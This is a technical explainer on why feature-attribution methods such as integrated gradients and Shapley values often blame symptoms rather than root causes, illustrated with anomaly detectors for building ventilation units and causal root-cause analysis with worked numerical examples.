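# Symptom versus cause in attributing failures of trained models to their inputs

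## What separates a symptom from a cause when a model's failure is attributed?

Attribution methods score a trained model's inputs, or its internal parts, by how much each contributed to an output. Engineers and researchers use them to find out what went wrong when a model makes a mistake or raises an alarm. The highest score often belongs to a symptom, which is a deviation that something further upstream fully explains. The root cause is the earliest point in the chain under study that departed from its normal behavior and whose correction would have prevented the failure.

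Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, describe an office ventilation unit whose temperature sensor fails intermittently, causing what looks like an airflow problem. The unit has a damper that controls airflow and a valve that controls the flow of hot water. When the sensor fails during business hours, the airflow reading is far above its setpoint (the value the control system tries to maintain), the hot-water valve stays open at around 100%, and the room temperature is below its own setpoint. The high airflow reading is a symptom, so replacing the airflow sensor would not fix the fault.

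### How feature attribution assigns blame

Sipple and Youssef trained an anomaly detector on past observations from 203 similar units. The detector is a neural network that takes 12 measurements from one moment and returns a number between 0 (anomalous) and 1 (normal). A technician can't tell from a score near 0 where to look. Feature attribution provides a hint by scoring how much each of the 12 inputs contributed to that output.

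A contribution only makes sense by comparison, so the method that Sipple and Youssef chose compares the input being explained with a baseline, which is a normal or reference input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by noting that people assign blame by imagining the supposed cause absent and seeing what changes. For an image network, the baseline can be a black image. Sipple and Youssef use a real observation that the detector scores as almost perfectly normal. They cluster such observations so that the pool covers different operating modes, such as heating and cooling, and then pick the one nearest to the anomaly.

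The method itself, integrated gradients, comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. It gives input number $i$ the score

$$IG_i(x) = \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,\delta\bigr)\, dt, \qquad \delta = x - x'$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ is the input being explained, $x'$ is the baseline and $\delta$ is the difference between them, so $\delta_i$ is, for example, how far the airflow is from its normal value. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, a point moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point, the partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the output changes when only input $i$ changes. The integral averages these slopes along the line.

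The averaging matters because the slope at a single point can be misleading. For example, suppose a function of one variable climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope at the input is zero, so a method that used only that slope would give $x$ no credit. Along the line from the baseline to the input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages to one half. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

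The scores of all inputs always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. (In the ventilation study low outputs mean trouble, so Sipple and Youssef reverse the sign and the blame adds up to the drop in normality.) Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method, integrated gradients, by listing properties like this one that any attribution should have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts how other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that only integrated gradients has all these properties, and offers new characterizations. The dispute makes little difference to the question of symptoms and causes, because the properties all concern a function and points in its input space, not how the airflow came to be high.

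The choice of baseline can also shift all the blame from one input to another. Sipple and Youssef describe an anomaly that is equally far from two normal operating modes. Depending on which mode the baseline point comes from, the method attributes the anomaly entirely to one measurement or entirely to a different one, and both answers are valid under its rules.

### What the ventilation study measured

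Sipple and Youssef tested the attributions against the judgment of expert technicians, who selected the measurements relevant to diagnosing the defect. Each selected measurement received an equal share of a total of 1, because the technicians found it impractical to weigh them against each other. The attribution error is the absolute difference between a measurement's share and the blame the method assigned to it, averaged over the 12 measurements. On the 406 anomalous observations from the unit with the broken temperature sensor, integrated gradients had a mean error of 7.5%. The mean error was 13.1% for SHAP, which builds on Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff), and 13.8% for LIME, which fits a simple approximation to the model around one input.

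The order of the three methods is clear, but the percentages make them look more accurate than they are. Because the technicians' shares add up to 1 and the error divides by 12, an explanation that assigned no blame would have an error of 8.3%, and one that put all its blame in the wrong places would have an error of 16.7%. Integrated gradients did a little better than assigning no blame, and the other two did worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since an explanation that assigns no blame is of no use to a technician. Still, if the blame adds up to 1, an error of 7.5% means that about 45% of it is somewhere other than where the technicians put it.

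Another difficulty is that the labels gave a measurement its share for helping a technician diagnose the defect, which a good symptom does. A low error therefore means that the method's results match technicians' judgment about where to look, but the error would be just as low if the labelled part had only reacted to a fault elsewhere.

Sipple and Youssef also follow a different unit, whose hot-water supply failed, through the first hour of its trouble:

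| Time | What happened in the unit | Where the blame fell |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | The supply water cools and the anomaly score starts to rise | The hot-water valve, as it opens further than normal |
| 11:54 | The valve is 100% open, against an expected 50% | About 74% on the valve |
| 12:00 | The room starts to cool and the airflow changes to compensate | Starts to shift towards the airflow |
| 12:24 | The airflow is more than twice its expected value | 43% and 41%, shared between valve and airflow |

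Neither the valve nor the airflow was ever at fault. The valve opened because the water was too cool, and the airflow changed because opening the valve was not enough. Even at 11:54, when the attribution was sharpest, it identified a symptom, though one right next to the fault.

Sipple and Youssef conclude from this case that the diagnosis remains ambiguous when there are too few independent measurements. They also note that the root cause gets harder to see as the system keeps changing after a fault, so a technician should focus on the attributions from the earliest anomalous observations.

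The point about measurements is hard to dispute, since a method can only attribute a failure to the inputs it receives. The advice about early observations works for the cold water but is less safe as a general rule. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) distinguish the moment a component fails from the moment its signal looks abnormal. The delay between the two varies by sensor, so a downstream sensor that reacts abruptly can raise the first alarm. One system they audited was a building benchmark with 48 fault cases, in which the analyzed data began about seven hours after each fault began. Most sensors were already off their usual values at the first reading, so the order in which they deviated carried little information. They tested rankings by size and time of deviation and rankings on learned causal graphs, but not integrated gradients. The delay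 nevertheless affects any method that relies on which deviation appears first.

A similar caution applies in cloud computing. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave a language-model agent a procedure for diagnosing service failures that included a preference for the earliest deviation. When they removed only that criterion, the agent solved a net 8 more cases. They do not claim that the gain is statistically significant.

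### What "51 of 53" means

Sipple and Youssef tested attributions on 53 actual failures. Technicians had labelled each failure with the part they replaced or reconfigured during the repair. The attributions succeeded in 51 cases, or 96%. An attribution succeeded if it picked out at least one measurement associated with the fault. If the damper had failed, for example, either the airflow setpoint or the airflow reading was enough.

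This result is useful for a maintenance team because the failures were real, the correct answers came from actual repairs, and the attribution nearly always led to the right part of the machine. In both misses, technicians repaired the unit long after the initial failure, which fits the advice about early observations.

The figure is weak evidence that the attributions find causes. Airflow also deviated in the unit with the broken temperature sensor and in the unit with cold water, so "airflow" is compatible with at least three different repairs. Naming airflow every time, without looking at any data, would have passed every damper case. The criterion also does not penalise an attribution for blaming unrelated measurements alongside the right one. Sipple and Youssef themselves treat the algorithm's output as symptoms, from which an expert works out the root cause.

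### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

To say what the expert adds, one needs a way of writing down what affects what. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from each cause to its direct effects; the direct causes of a variable are its parents. For the unit with the broken sensor, a plausible graph contains this chain:

sensor fault → temperature reading → controller command → valve and damper positions → airflow

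Each of the 12 measurements also has an arrow of its own to the anomaly score, because the detector reads them all. Feature attribution divides the score among these last arrows only. The arrows that connect the measurements to each other, which carry the fault from the sensor to the airflow, do not appear in the formula. (The real system also contains a loop, since warm air changes the temperature that the sensor reads next. A graph can handle this with a separate copy of each variable for each moment, so that all arrows run forward in time.)

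*Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis Method for AHU Using 1-D CNN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces such a chain through a cooling system. Suppose the supply air sensor begins to read too high. The controller signals for more chilled water, the flow increases, and the air cools until the faulty reading matches the setpoint again. The command, the water flow and the temperature of the returning water all shift at almost the same time. A fault in a sensor that the controller does not use, such as the one on the returning water, affects only that sensor's reading. The cause and the symptom are then in the same input, and attributing the failure to that input would be correct.

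Feedback can hide a faulty sensor. Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, explain that a sensor with a steady bias soon reads close to normal because the controller adjusts valves, fans and dampers until it does, so the deviation appears in those parts instead.

In a shopping mall, the fan-pressure sensor in an air-handling unit malfunctioned. The control system uses that sensor's reading to set the fan's speed. In *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults*, Meas, Machlev and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to name the type of fault and applied SHAP to a case of this fault. Fan speed received 68.26% of the contribution and fan pressure 12.9%, even though the classifier's label for this fault names the pressure sensor and fan speed is downstream of it.

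Where the causal chain starts depends on who is asking. Chen, Fricke and colleagues (2026) distinguish contributing causes, faults, symptoms and impacts in *Development of FDD-ON*, which presents a standard vocabulary for faults in building systems. They note that some diagnostic tools list abnormal airflow as a fault when it is a symptom of one. A stuck damper counts as a fault in their scheme, but it may be stuck because a wire came loose or because its motor failed, and the two repairs differ greatly in cost. This is why the definition of a root cause refers to the chain under study.

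The definition also requires that correcting the root cause would have prevented the failure. A correction is an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Suppose a technician sets the damper by hand to bring the airflow to its setpoint. The airflow reading is now normal and the anomaly score may improve, but the temperature sensor still fails and the valve stays open. If the technician replaces the sensor instead, the valve and the airflow both recover. Integrated gradients also changes values, but only in the list of numbers that the detector receives. Moving the airflow entry towards its baseline shows how the detector responds, but leaves the physical damper unchanged.

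A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different, such as how the same afternoon would have gone, with the same weather and the same people in the room, if the sensor had worked. Nobody can rerun an afternoon in a real building, but it can be rerun in a simulation. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated a month of ventilation under several controllers, with identical occupancy, weather and random disturbances for each. One controller used readings from a drifting carbon-dioxide sensor and another used the true concentration. With the drift at eight times its nominal level, the two controllers made different decisions 7% of the time, yet air quality, energy use and comfort hardly differed. The data are synthetic, but the same reasoning applies to real buildings.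 Although the sensor was faulty and upstream of everything else, it was not the root cause of any serious failure, because correcting it would have changed almost nothing.

### Where a cause can lie

In the cases so far, the detector was right to raise the alarm, and the cause was in the building, upstream of the model's input. For a language model, the corresponding cause would be in the prompt or in whatever produced the text that the model reads.

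The detector can also raise a false alarm in a healthy building. Suppose the sensor works and the water is hot, but the detector still returns a score near 0 on a cold morning. The 12 numbers are accurate, so the fault lies in the model's computation. Integrated gradients would still divide the blame among valve, airflow and the rest, and the shares would still add up. Finding this fault requires intervening inside the network, for instance with activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with its value from another.

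On a graph that includes the training data as a parent of the model's weights, the faulty computation can itself be a symptom. Sipple and Youssef's detector learned from unlabelled records of other units. If those records had contained few cold mornings, the network would have had little evidence that a wide-open valve is normal in winter. If many of the units had had broken sensors, it might have learned to score the fault as normal and raised no alarm. In both cases the root cause would lie in training, and an engineer could test for it by retraining on different data. Adjusting the weights could stop the false alarms, but the next detector trained on the same records would probably have the same defect.

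Attribution scores alone are not enough to locate the cause among these places. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to their list of properties because no experimental test they could think of separated a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method or from side effects of altering the data. Meas and colleagues give a similar reason for not judging their classifiers by the explanations: an explanation may misrepresent the model, or the underlying problem may be inaccurate data, poor tuning or over-fitting, in which a model matches its training examples too closely to work well on new ones.

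## Why do attribution methods blame variables downstream of the fault?

A feature attribution describes the model's function, which does not contain the causal links among the measurements. If a detector reacts mainly to airflow, an accurate attribution assigns most of the blame to airflow, even if the airflow rose only because a temperature sensor broke.

Integrated gradients uses only this function and a baseline. Shapley values, the other main family of attribution methods, come in several versions, some of which also use information about how the inputs relate to each other. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which version is right.

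### Shapley values and their versions

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as the players, and the gap between the model's output and its average output as the payoff. Imagine that the inputs become known one at a time, in a random order. Each input earns the change in the expected output at the moment it becomes known, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

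$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already known, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of one half.

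Like the scores from integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the whole change in the output. Shapley proved that no other rule does this while also giving zero to players who never add anything, treating interchangeable players equally and being linear in $v$. The proof assumes $v$ is given, but a network that expects 12 numbers can't run on five, so someone has to decide what replaces the missing seven. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes this as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

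Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, compare three options:

| Version | $v(S)$ | What replaces the unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | Values from their usual distribution, whatever the known inputs are |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Values that usually accompany the known ones |
| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | Values that would follow if someone set the known inputs by hand |

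In these formulas, $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the observed values of the known inputs, $X$ is a randomly drawn observation, $X_{\bar S}$ is the part of $X$ outside $S$, and $do$ marks an intervention. If the inputs are independent of each other, all three versions give the same scores.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead keeps only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, and fills in the unknown inputs conditionally. An effect then gets credit only for what its causes have not already accounted for. The drawback is that interchangeable inputs no longer get equal scores.

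### One fault, two detectors

An example with two measurements shows how the versions differ. Let $T$ be the deviation of the temperature reading from normal and $A$ the deviation of the airflow. Both deviations average 0, and the controller adjusts the airflow so that $A = 2T$. A broken sensor produces $T = 3$, so the controller raises the airflow, giving $A = 6$.

Suppose the detector returns $A$, with higher numbers meaning more trouble. It outputs 6 instead of the normal 0, so there are 6 points of blame to divide.

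For integrated gradients, the slope is 1 for $A$ and 0 for $T$, so $A$ gets $6 \times 1 = 6$ and $T$ gets $3 \times 0 = 0$.

Shapley values need four numbers. With nothing known, $v = 0$, and with both inputs known, $v = 6$. With only $A$ known, $v = 6$ in every version, because the detector returns $A$. The versions differ only in $v(T)$, the output to expect when only the temperature reading is known:

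- Marginal: the airflow keeps its usual average, so $v(T) = 0$. Then $T$ gets $\tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(6-6) = 0$, and $A$ gets $\tfrac12(6-0) + \tfrac12(6-0) = 6$.
- Conditional: a temperature deviation of 3 goes with an airflow deviation of 6, so $v(T) = 6$. Then $T$ gets $\tfrac12(6-0) + \tfrac12(6-6) = 3$, and $A$ gets the same.
- Causal: if someone set the temperature reading to 3, the controller would raise the airflow to 6. Again $v(T) = 6$, and each input gets 3.
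- Asymmetric: only the order with $T$ first counts, so $T$ gets $6 - 0 = 6$ and $A$ gets $6 - 6 = 0$.

If the detector instead returns $2T$, its output is also 6. The slope is 2 for $T$ and 0 for $A$, so integrated gradients gives all 6 to $T$. In every Shapley version $v(T)$ is now 6, but $v(A)$ depends on the version. In the marginal version the temperature reading keeps its average of 0, so $v(A) = 0$. In the causal version $v(A)$ is also 0, because forcing the airflow up by hand does not change the temperature reading in this simplified unit. Both versions give $T$ a score of $\tfrac12(6-0) + \tfrac12(6-0) = 6$ and $A$ a score of 0. In the conditional version, an airflow deviation of 6 goes with a temperature deviation of 3, so $v(A) = 6$ and each input still gets 3. With $T$ first, the asymmetric version again gives $T$ all 6.

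| Method | Detector returns $A$ | Detector returns $2T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | $T$ 0, $A$ 6 | $T$ 6, $A$ 0 |
| Marginal Shapley | $T$ 0, $A$ 6 | $T$ 6, $A$ 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | $T$ 3, $A$ 3 | $T$ 3, $A$ 3 |
| Causal Shapley | $T$ 3, $A$ 3 | $T$ 6, $A$ 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | $T$ 6, $A$ 0 | $T$ 6, $A$ 0 |

The same sensor is broken in both columns. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley move all the blame from airflow to temperature because the detector changed, not the building.

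All detectors of the form $wA + (1-w)2T$ match one another's output on every observation the unit can produce. The training data therefore don't determine $w$, and which of these detectors an engineer ends up with may be an accident of training. Marginal Shapley gives $A$ a score of $6w$ and $T$ a score of $6(1-w)$. At $w = 1.5$, airflow gets 9 and temperature gets −3, as if the broken sensor's reading were evidence that the unit is healthy.

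Causal Shapley gives $T$ only half the blame in the first column because in half of the orderings someone has already set the airflow to 6 by hand. Setting the temperature reading after that does not change the detector's inputs.

The asymmetric version points to the temperature reading for both detectors, but largely because the user placed $T$ first. With $A$ first, it would give $A$ all 6 points for either detector. Even with $T$ first, if the airflow sensor had failed instead, so that $T = 0$ and $A = 6$, it would attribute the first detector's alarm entirely to $A$, because a normal temperature reading accounts for none of it. The feedback loop in a real unit also makes the order harder to choose.

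### Explaining the detector or explaining the building

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, proposed conditional expectations but computed marginal ones because they are easier to estimate. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that SHAP should use marginal expectations rather than conditional ones.

The argument separates an object's real features from the numbers entered into an algorithm. The two normally match, but a programmer can change one entry and leave the others as they were. The average output under such an intervention is exactly the marginal expectation. To calculate it, one only needs to know that the algorithm's inputs cause its output, not how the real features affect each other.

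Janzing and colleagues support this with a function of two binary inputs that are always equal. The function returns the first input and ignores the second. When both are 1, the conditional version still gives the second input a score of 1/4, which is wrong if the score is meant to show what the function uses. The marginal version gives it 0.

This is a good reason to use marginal scores for debugging a detector. The scores in the first column of the table, 6 for airflow and 0 for temperature, correctly predict that entering a normal airflow value would silence the alarm and that entering a normal temperature value would not. But a technician who took the 0 to mean the temperature sensor was fine would leave the broken part in place. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the choice of $v$.

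Heskes and colleagues object that marginal scores count only direct effects and so ignore root causes that act through other inputs. They divide each causal Shapley value into a direct part, from changing the input itself, and an indirect part, from the resulting changes in other inputs. For the detector that returns $A$, the 3 points for temperature are entirely indirect and the 3 for airflow are entirely direct.

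Their real-data example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from the season, the weather and the long-term trend. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores are nevertheless almost the same for both days and attribute the predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric scores attribute them mostly to the season, and the causal scores attribute them to both.

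Heskes and colleagues generally favor the causal version, but they accept that the asymmetric one may be preferable when events follow a clear order in time, because people then tend to blame the root cause. They worry mainly that the asymmetric version is unstable. For example, suppose a function returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a score of 1/4. If the user declares that the first input precedes the second, the scores jump to 0 and 1/2, even if the supposed causal link has no strength.

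Conditional scores can expose proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) connects these scores to the view that an input matters if it carries information about the output, whether or not the model reads it. In redlining, for example, lenders refused loans by neighborhood, which excluded racial groups. A lending model might likewise never read an applicant's race and still make decisions that closely track it. In the ventilation unit, a conditional score of 3 for airflow means that someone who saw only the airflow could predict the alarm, even when the alarm comes from the detector that returns $2T$.

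These scores are a poor guide to repairs because a cause and its effect each carry information about the other. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that for two inputs the conditional scores are the average of the scores under two causal assumptions, one in which the first input drives the second and one in which the second drives the first. In the example, $T$ gets all 6 points if temperature drives airflow and $A$ gets all 6 if airflow drives temperature, so the average is 3 each. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and recommends the marginal one.

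Conditional scores also depend on which variables are included. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of an input changes the scores of the others. If the unit had a second airflow sensor that duplicated $A$, then $T$, $A$ and the copy would get 2 points each. The temperature reading's share would fall from a half to a third, although neither the fault nor the detector had changed.

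Both approaches also have practical problems. The marginal version evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as $T = 3$ with $A = 0$, where training did not constrain its output. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved fairly on the artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair. The conditional version avoids impossible inputs but requires estimating how every group of inputs relates to the rest, and 12 measurements form 4,096 groups. These estimates are especially doubtful for anomalies, because a faulty unit may produce values that no normal record contains.

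The choice between marginal and conditional scores has no general answer. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper, presents two real-world cases that favor different versions for different uses. Sarpong and Commey largely agree. They say a marginal score describes how the prediction would change if someone forced an input to its reference value, while a conditional score describes how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the input. They consider the marginal version natural for debugging and causal reasoning, but only on the assumption that one can change the inputs independently. In the ventilation unit, that assumption holds for entries in a spreadsheet but not for the temperature reading in a running unit, because the controller will change the airflow in response.

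Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want every study to report which version it used. In practice, the software's default often determines the version. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for models built from decision trees, default to the marginal version. Users may not notice the consequences. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit in which the explanations analysts found clearest came from a version that treats every missing input as independent of all the others, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

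### Blame for inputs with no link to the fault

Airflow at least carries the effect of the broken sensor, but attribution methods can also blame an input that has no connection to the fault. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses such inputs as suppressor variables. A suppressor contains no information about the target by itself, but it helps a model remove a disturbance from another input that does. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and attribution methods will then give age a score.

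*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) presents the simplest case, in which one input mixes the signal with a disturbance and another contains only the disturbance. For example, suppose the airflow deviation in a ventilation unit is $A = F + W$, where $F$ is the effect of a fault and $W$ is a harmless effect of wind that the unit measures separately. The ideal detector returns $A - W = F$. On a windy day with a small fault, if $F = 2$ and $W = 5$, then $A = 7$ and the detector returns 2.

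If all the averages are 0, and if $F$ and $W$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the scores are:

| Method | Airflow | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, marginal Shapley | 7 | −5 |
| Causal Shapley | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| Conditional Shapley | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, wind first | 2 | 0 |

Wind has nothing to do with the fault, but only the asymmetric version gives it a score of zero. In that version, wind enters first, and wind alone does not change the expected output. The causal version gives wind a nonzero score because, in one of the two orders, someone sets the airflow to 7 by hand while the wind is still unknown. The detector's expected output is then 7, and learning about the wind lowers it to 2.

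*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives similar results for the broader case where the informative input and the suppressor share correlated noise. The best possible classifier gives the suppressor a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the informative input, where $c$ is the correlation of the noise and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations in the informative input and the suppressor. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in the informative input, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude. Keeping only the top scores would therefore not solve the problem. Integrated gradients, LIME and both the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. The methods that gave it zero used the correlations in the data, for instance by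 measuring how each input varies with the model's output.

These scores again describe the model accurately, since it does subtract the wind, so they pass tests that examine only the model. A common test removes a highly scored input and checks whether the model performs worse. Haufe and colleagues note that removing a suppressor does make the model worse, so the suppressor's high score passes the test.

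Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example of how this can mislead. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raise blood glucose, so if glucose is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes a less likely explanation. Shapley values based on observed data therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. The causal version from Heskes and colleagues has the same problem in this example.

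Martin and Haufe propose observing the input being scored while intervening on the other known inputs. If someone sets the glucose level by hand, it no longer carries information about diabetes, so breakfast has nothing to explain away and gets a score of 0. The method still requires a causal graph, which in most applications takes expert knowledge to draw.

### What the function leaves out

Every version that improved on marginal scores in these examples used information from outside the detector. The conditional version needs data about how the inputs vary together, and the causal and asymmetric versions also need a causal order. In *shapr* (2025), a software package that offers the causal and asymmetric versions, the user must supply at least a partial order and, for causal scores, state which groups of inputs share a hidden common cause.

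In *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) distinguish localization, which identifies the anomalous features, from interpretation, which divides an anomaly score among the inputs. They argue that rigorous localization requires a physical or causal model of the system. Such a model is often unavailable, so they offer interpretation as a source of partial clues.

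Attribution methods blame downstream variables partly because a fault in one input can make healthy inputs look bad. Many detectors learn to rebuild normal observations from a compressed version and raise an alarm when the rebuilt values differ from the real ones. Takeishi and Kawahara warn that a normal input can have a large error in such a detector if the inputs that usually vary with it are anomalous.

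Their version of Shapley values replaces the unknown inputs with nearby values that make the observation look as normal as possible. It suits anomaly scores better than a fixed baseline does, but it still works on the detector alone. Suppose the detector returns the size of $A$ and the search for nearby values can reach normal airflow. If only $T = 3$ is known, the method can set $A$ to 0, which removes the alarm. If only $A = 6$ is known, the alarm stays at 6, so airflow again gets all the blame.

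Even a perfect causal graph of the 12 measurements would leave out the broken sensor, which is not one of the detector's inputs. The sensor causes the readings, so changing the readings cannot repair it. Another variant, do-Shapley, measures how interventions on the inputs affect the real target instead of the model's output. Martin and Haufe show that it therefore gives every input a score of zero when the target causes the inputs. Those scores correctly describe the effects of changing the readings, but a technician needs to infer what produced the readings.

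## Can a causal graph lead back to the fault?

A technician can use a causal graph to check whether an abnormal reading is still abnormal given its direct causes. In the unit with the broken temperature sensor, the airflow is unusually high for the building but normal given the temperature reading the controller receives. No other measurement explains that temperature reading, so the search for the fault should start there.

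*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) turned this check into a method. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) developed it further. Both papers assume that the graph is already known and that its arrows form no loops.

### Scoring a variable against its causes

The method describes each variable with a structural equation:

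$$X_j = g_j(PA_j, N_j)$$

Here $PA_j$ stands for the parents of $X_j$, and the noise term $N_j$ for everything else that affects $X_j$. The noise terms are independent of each other. For the temperature reading, the noise includes the sensor's own errors, so the model can represent a broken sensor as an unusual noise value even though the sensor is not one of the measurements.

The next ingredient is a measure of how abnormal a value is:

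$$S(x) = -\log P\{f(X) \ge f(x)\}$$

The function $f$ ranks values by how extreme they are, for instance by their distance from the mean. A value scores 4.6 if only 1 observation in 100 is at least as extreme, and 6.9 if only 1 in 1,000 is.

Janzing and colleagues prefer this probability score to counting standard deviations, which can make an effect look far more abnormal than its cause. If $Y = X^3$, for example, the gap between the counts for $X$ and $Y$ grows without limit as $X$ gets larger. Their probability scores are equal, because $Y$ is extreme exactly when $X$ is.

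The conditional score $S(x_j \mid pa_j)$ uses the same formula, but with the distribution that $X_j$ normally has when its parents take their observed values. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and $N$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose someone sets $X$ to 2, and $N$ happens to be 1, so $Y = 3$. The standard deviation of $Y$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so $Y$ is $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$ standard deviations from its mean, while $X$ is 2 from its own, and anyone looking for the strongest outlier would blame $Y$.

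| Value | Chance of a value at least this high | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $X = 2$ | 2.3% | 3.8 |
| $Y = 3$ | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| $Y = 3$, given $X = 2$ | 16% | 1.8 |

Given $X$, the value of $Y$ is unremarkable, so $Y$ is a symptom.

An effect can have a higher score than its cause, as it does here, but rarely a much higher one. Janzing and colleagues prove that if $X$'s score is at least $c$, the probability that $Y$'s score is at least $c + \Delta$ is at most $e^{-\Delta}$. For $\Delta = 3$, this bound is about 5%.

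They also tried conditional scores on three English rivers that meet just above a measuring station. On March 16, 2019, the flow at the station was 9.58 standard deviations from its mean, but only 2.39 from the value predicted from the upstream flows. Most of the flood at the station was a symptom of high water in the tributaries. Three days earlier, this station and the three upstream all had high conditional scores, possibly because of heavy rain that morning. The method could not identify rain as a cause because rain was not in the graph.

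A high conditional score also doesn't show what went wrong at that variable. The disturbance may have been unusually large, or something may have broken so that the structural equation no longer holds. In the ventilation unit, the temperature reading could score high because the sensor failed or because the room really is at that temperature. Measuring the room with a second thermometer would show which.

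### Dividing an alarm among noise terms

Conditional scores rate each variable separately, but a technician usually wants to explain one particular alarm. Budhathoki and colleagues ask a counterfactual question for each variable: would the target still have been this extreme if that variable had worked normally? To answer it, they replace the variable's noise value with random draws from its normal distribution and leave the rest of the case as it was. The contribution of noise term $j$ is

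$$C(j \mid I) = \log \frac{P_I\{f(Y) \ge f(y)\}}{P_{I \cup \{j\}}\{f(Y) \ge f(y)\}}$$

where $y$ is the observed value of the target $Y$, $I$ is the set of noise terms already replaced, and $P_I$ is the probability of a target value at least as extreme after those replacements. The contribution is large if normal noise at $j$ would have made the alarm much less likely. Because it depends on which terms were replaced first, Budhathoki and colleagues average it over all orders, as Shapley values do. The averages add up to the target's outlier score.

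In the example with $Y = 3$, drawing only $X$ afresh gives a value of at least 3 in 2.3% of cases, drawing only $N$ afresh does so in 16%, and drawing both does so in 1.7%. On the log scale these are 3.78, 1.84 and 4.08. The score of 4.08 then splits as follows:

- $X$ gets $\tfrac12[3.78 + (4.08 - 1.84)] = 3.01$.
- $N$ gets $\tfrac12[1.84 + (4.08 - 3.78)] = 1.07$.

About three quarters of the blame goes to $X$.

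Working with noise terms also changes the results for the two ventilation detectors. One returns the airflow deviation $A$, and the other returns $2T$, twice the temperature deviation. The controller sets $A = 2T$, so in noise terms $T = N_T$ and $A = 2N_T + N_A$. The first detector therefore computes $2N_T + N_A$ and the second computes $2N_T$. The broken sensor gives $N_T = 3$ and $N_A = 0$. Integrated gradients over the noise terms gives $N_T$ a score of $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $N_A$ a score of 0 for both detectors, so the blame no longer depends on the detector. The marginal, conditional and causal versions of Shapley values also agree, because the noise terms are independent.

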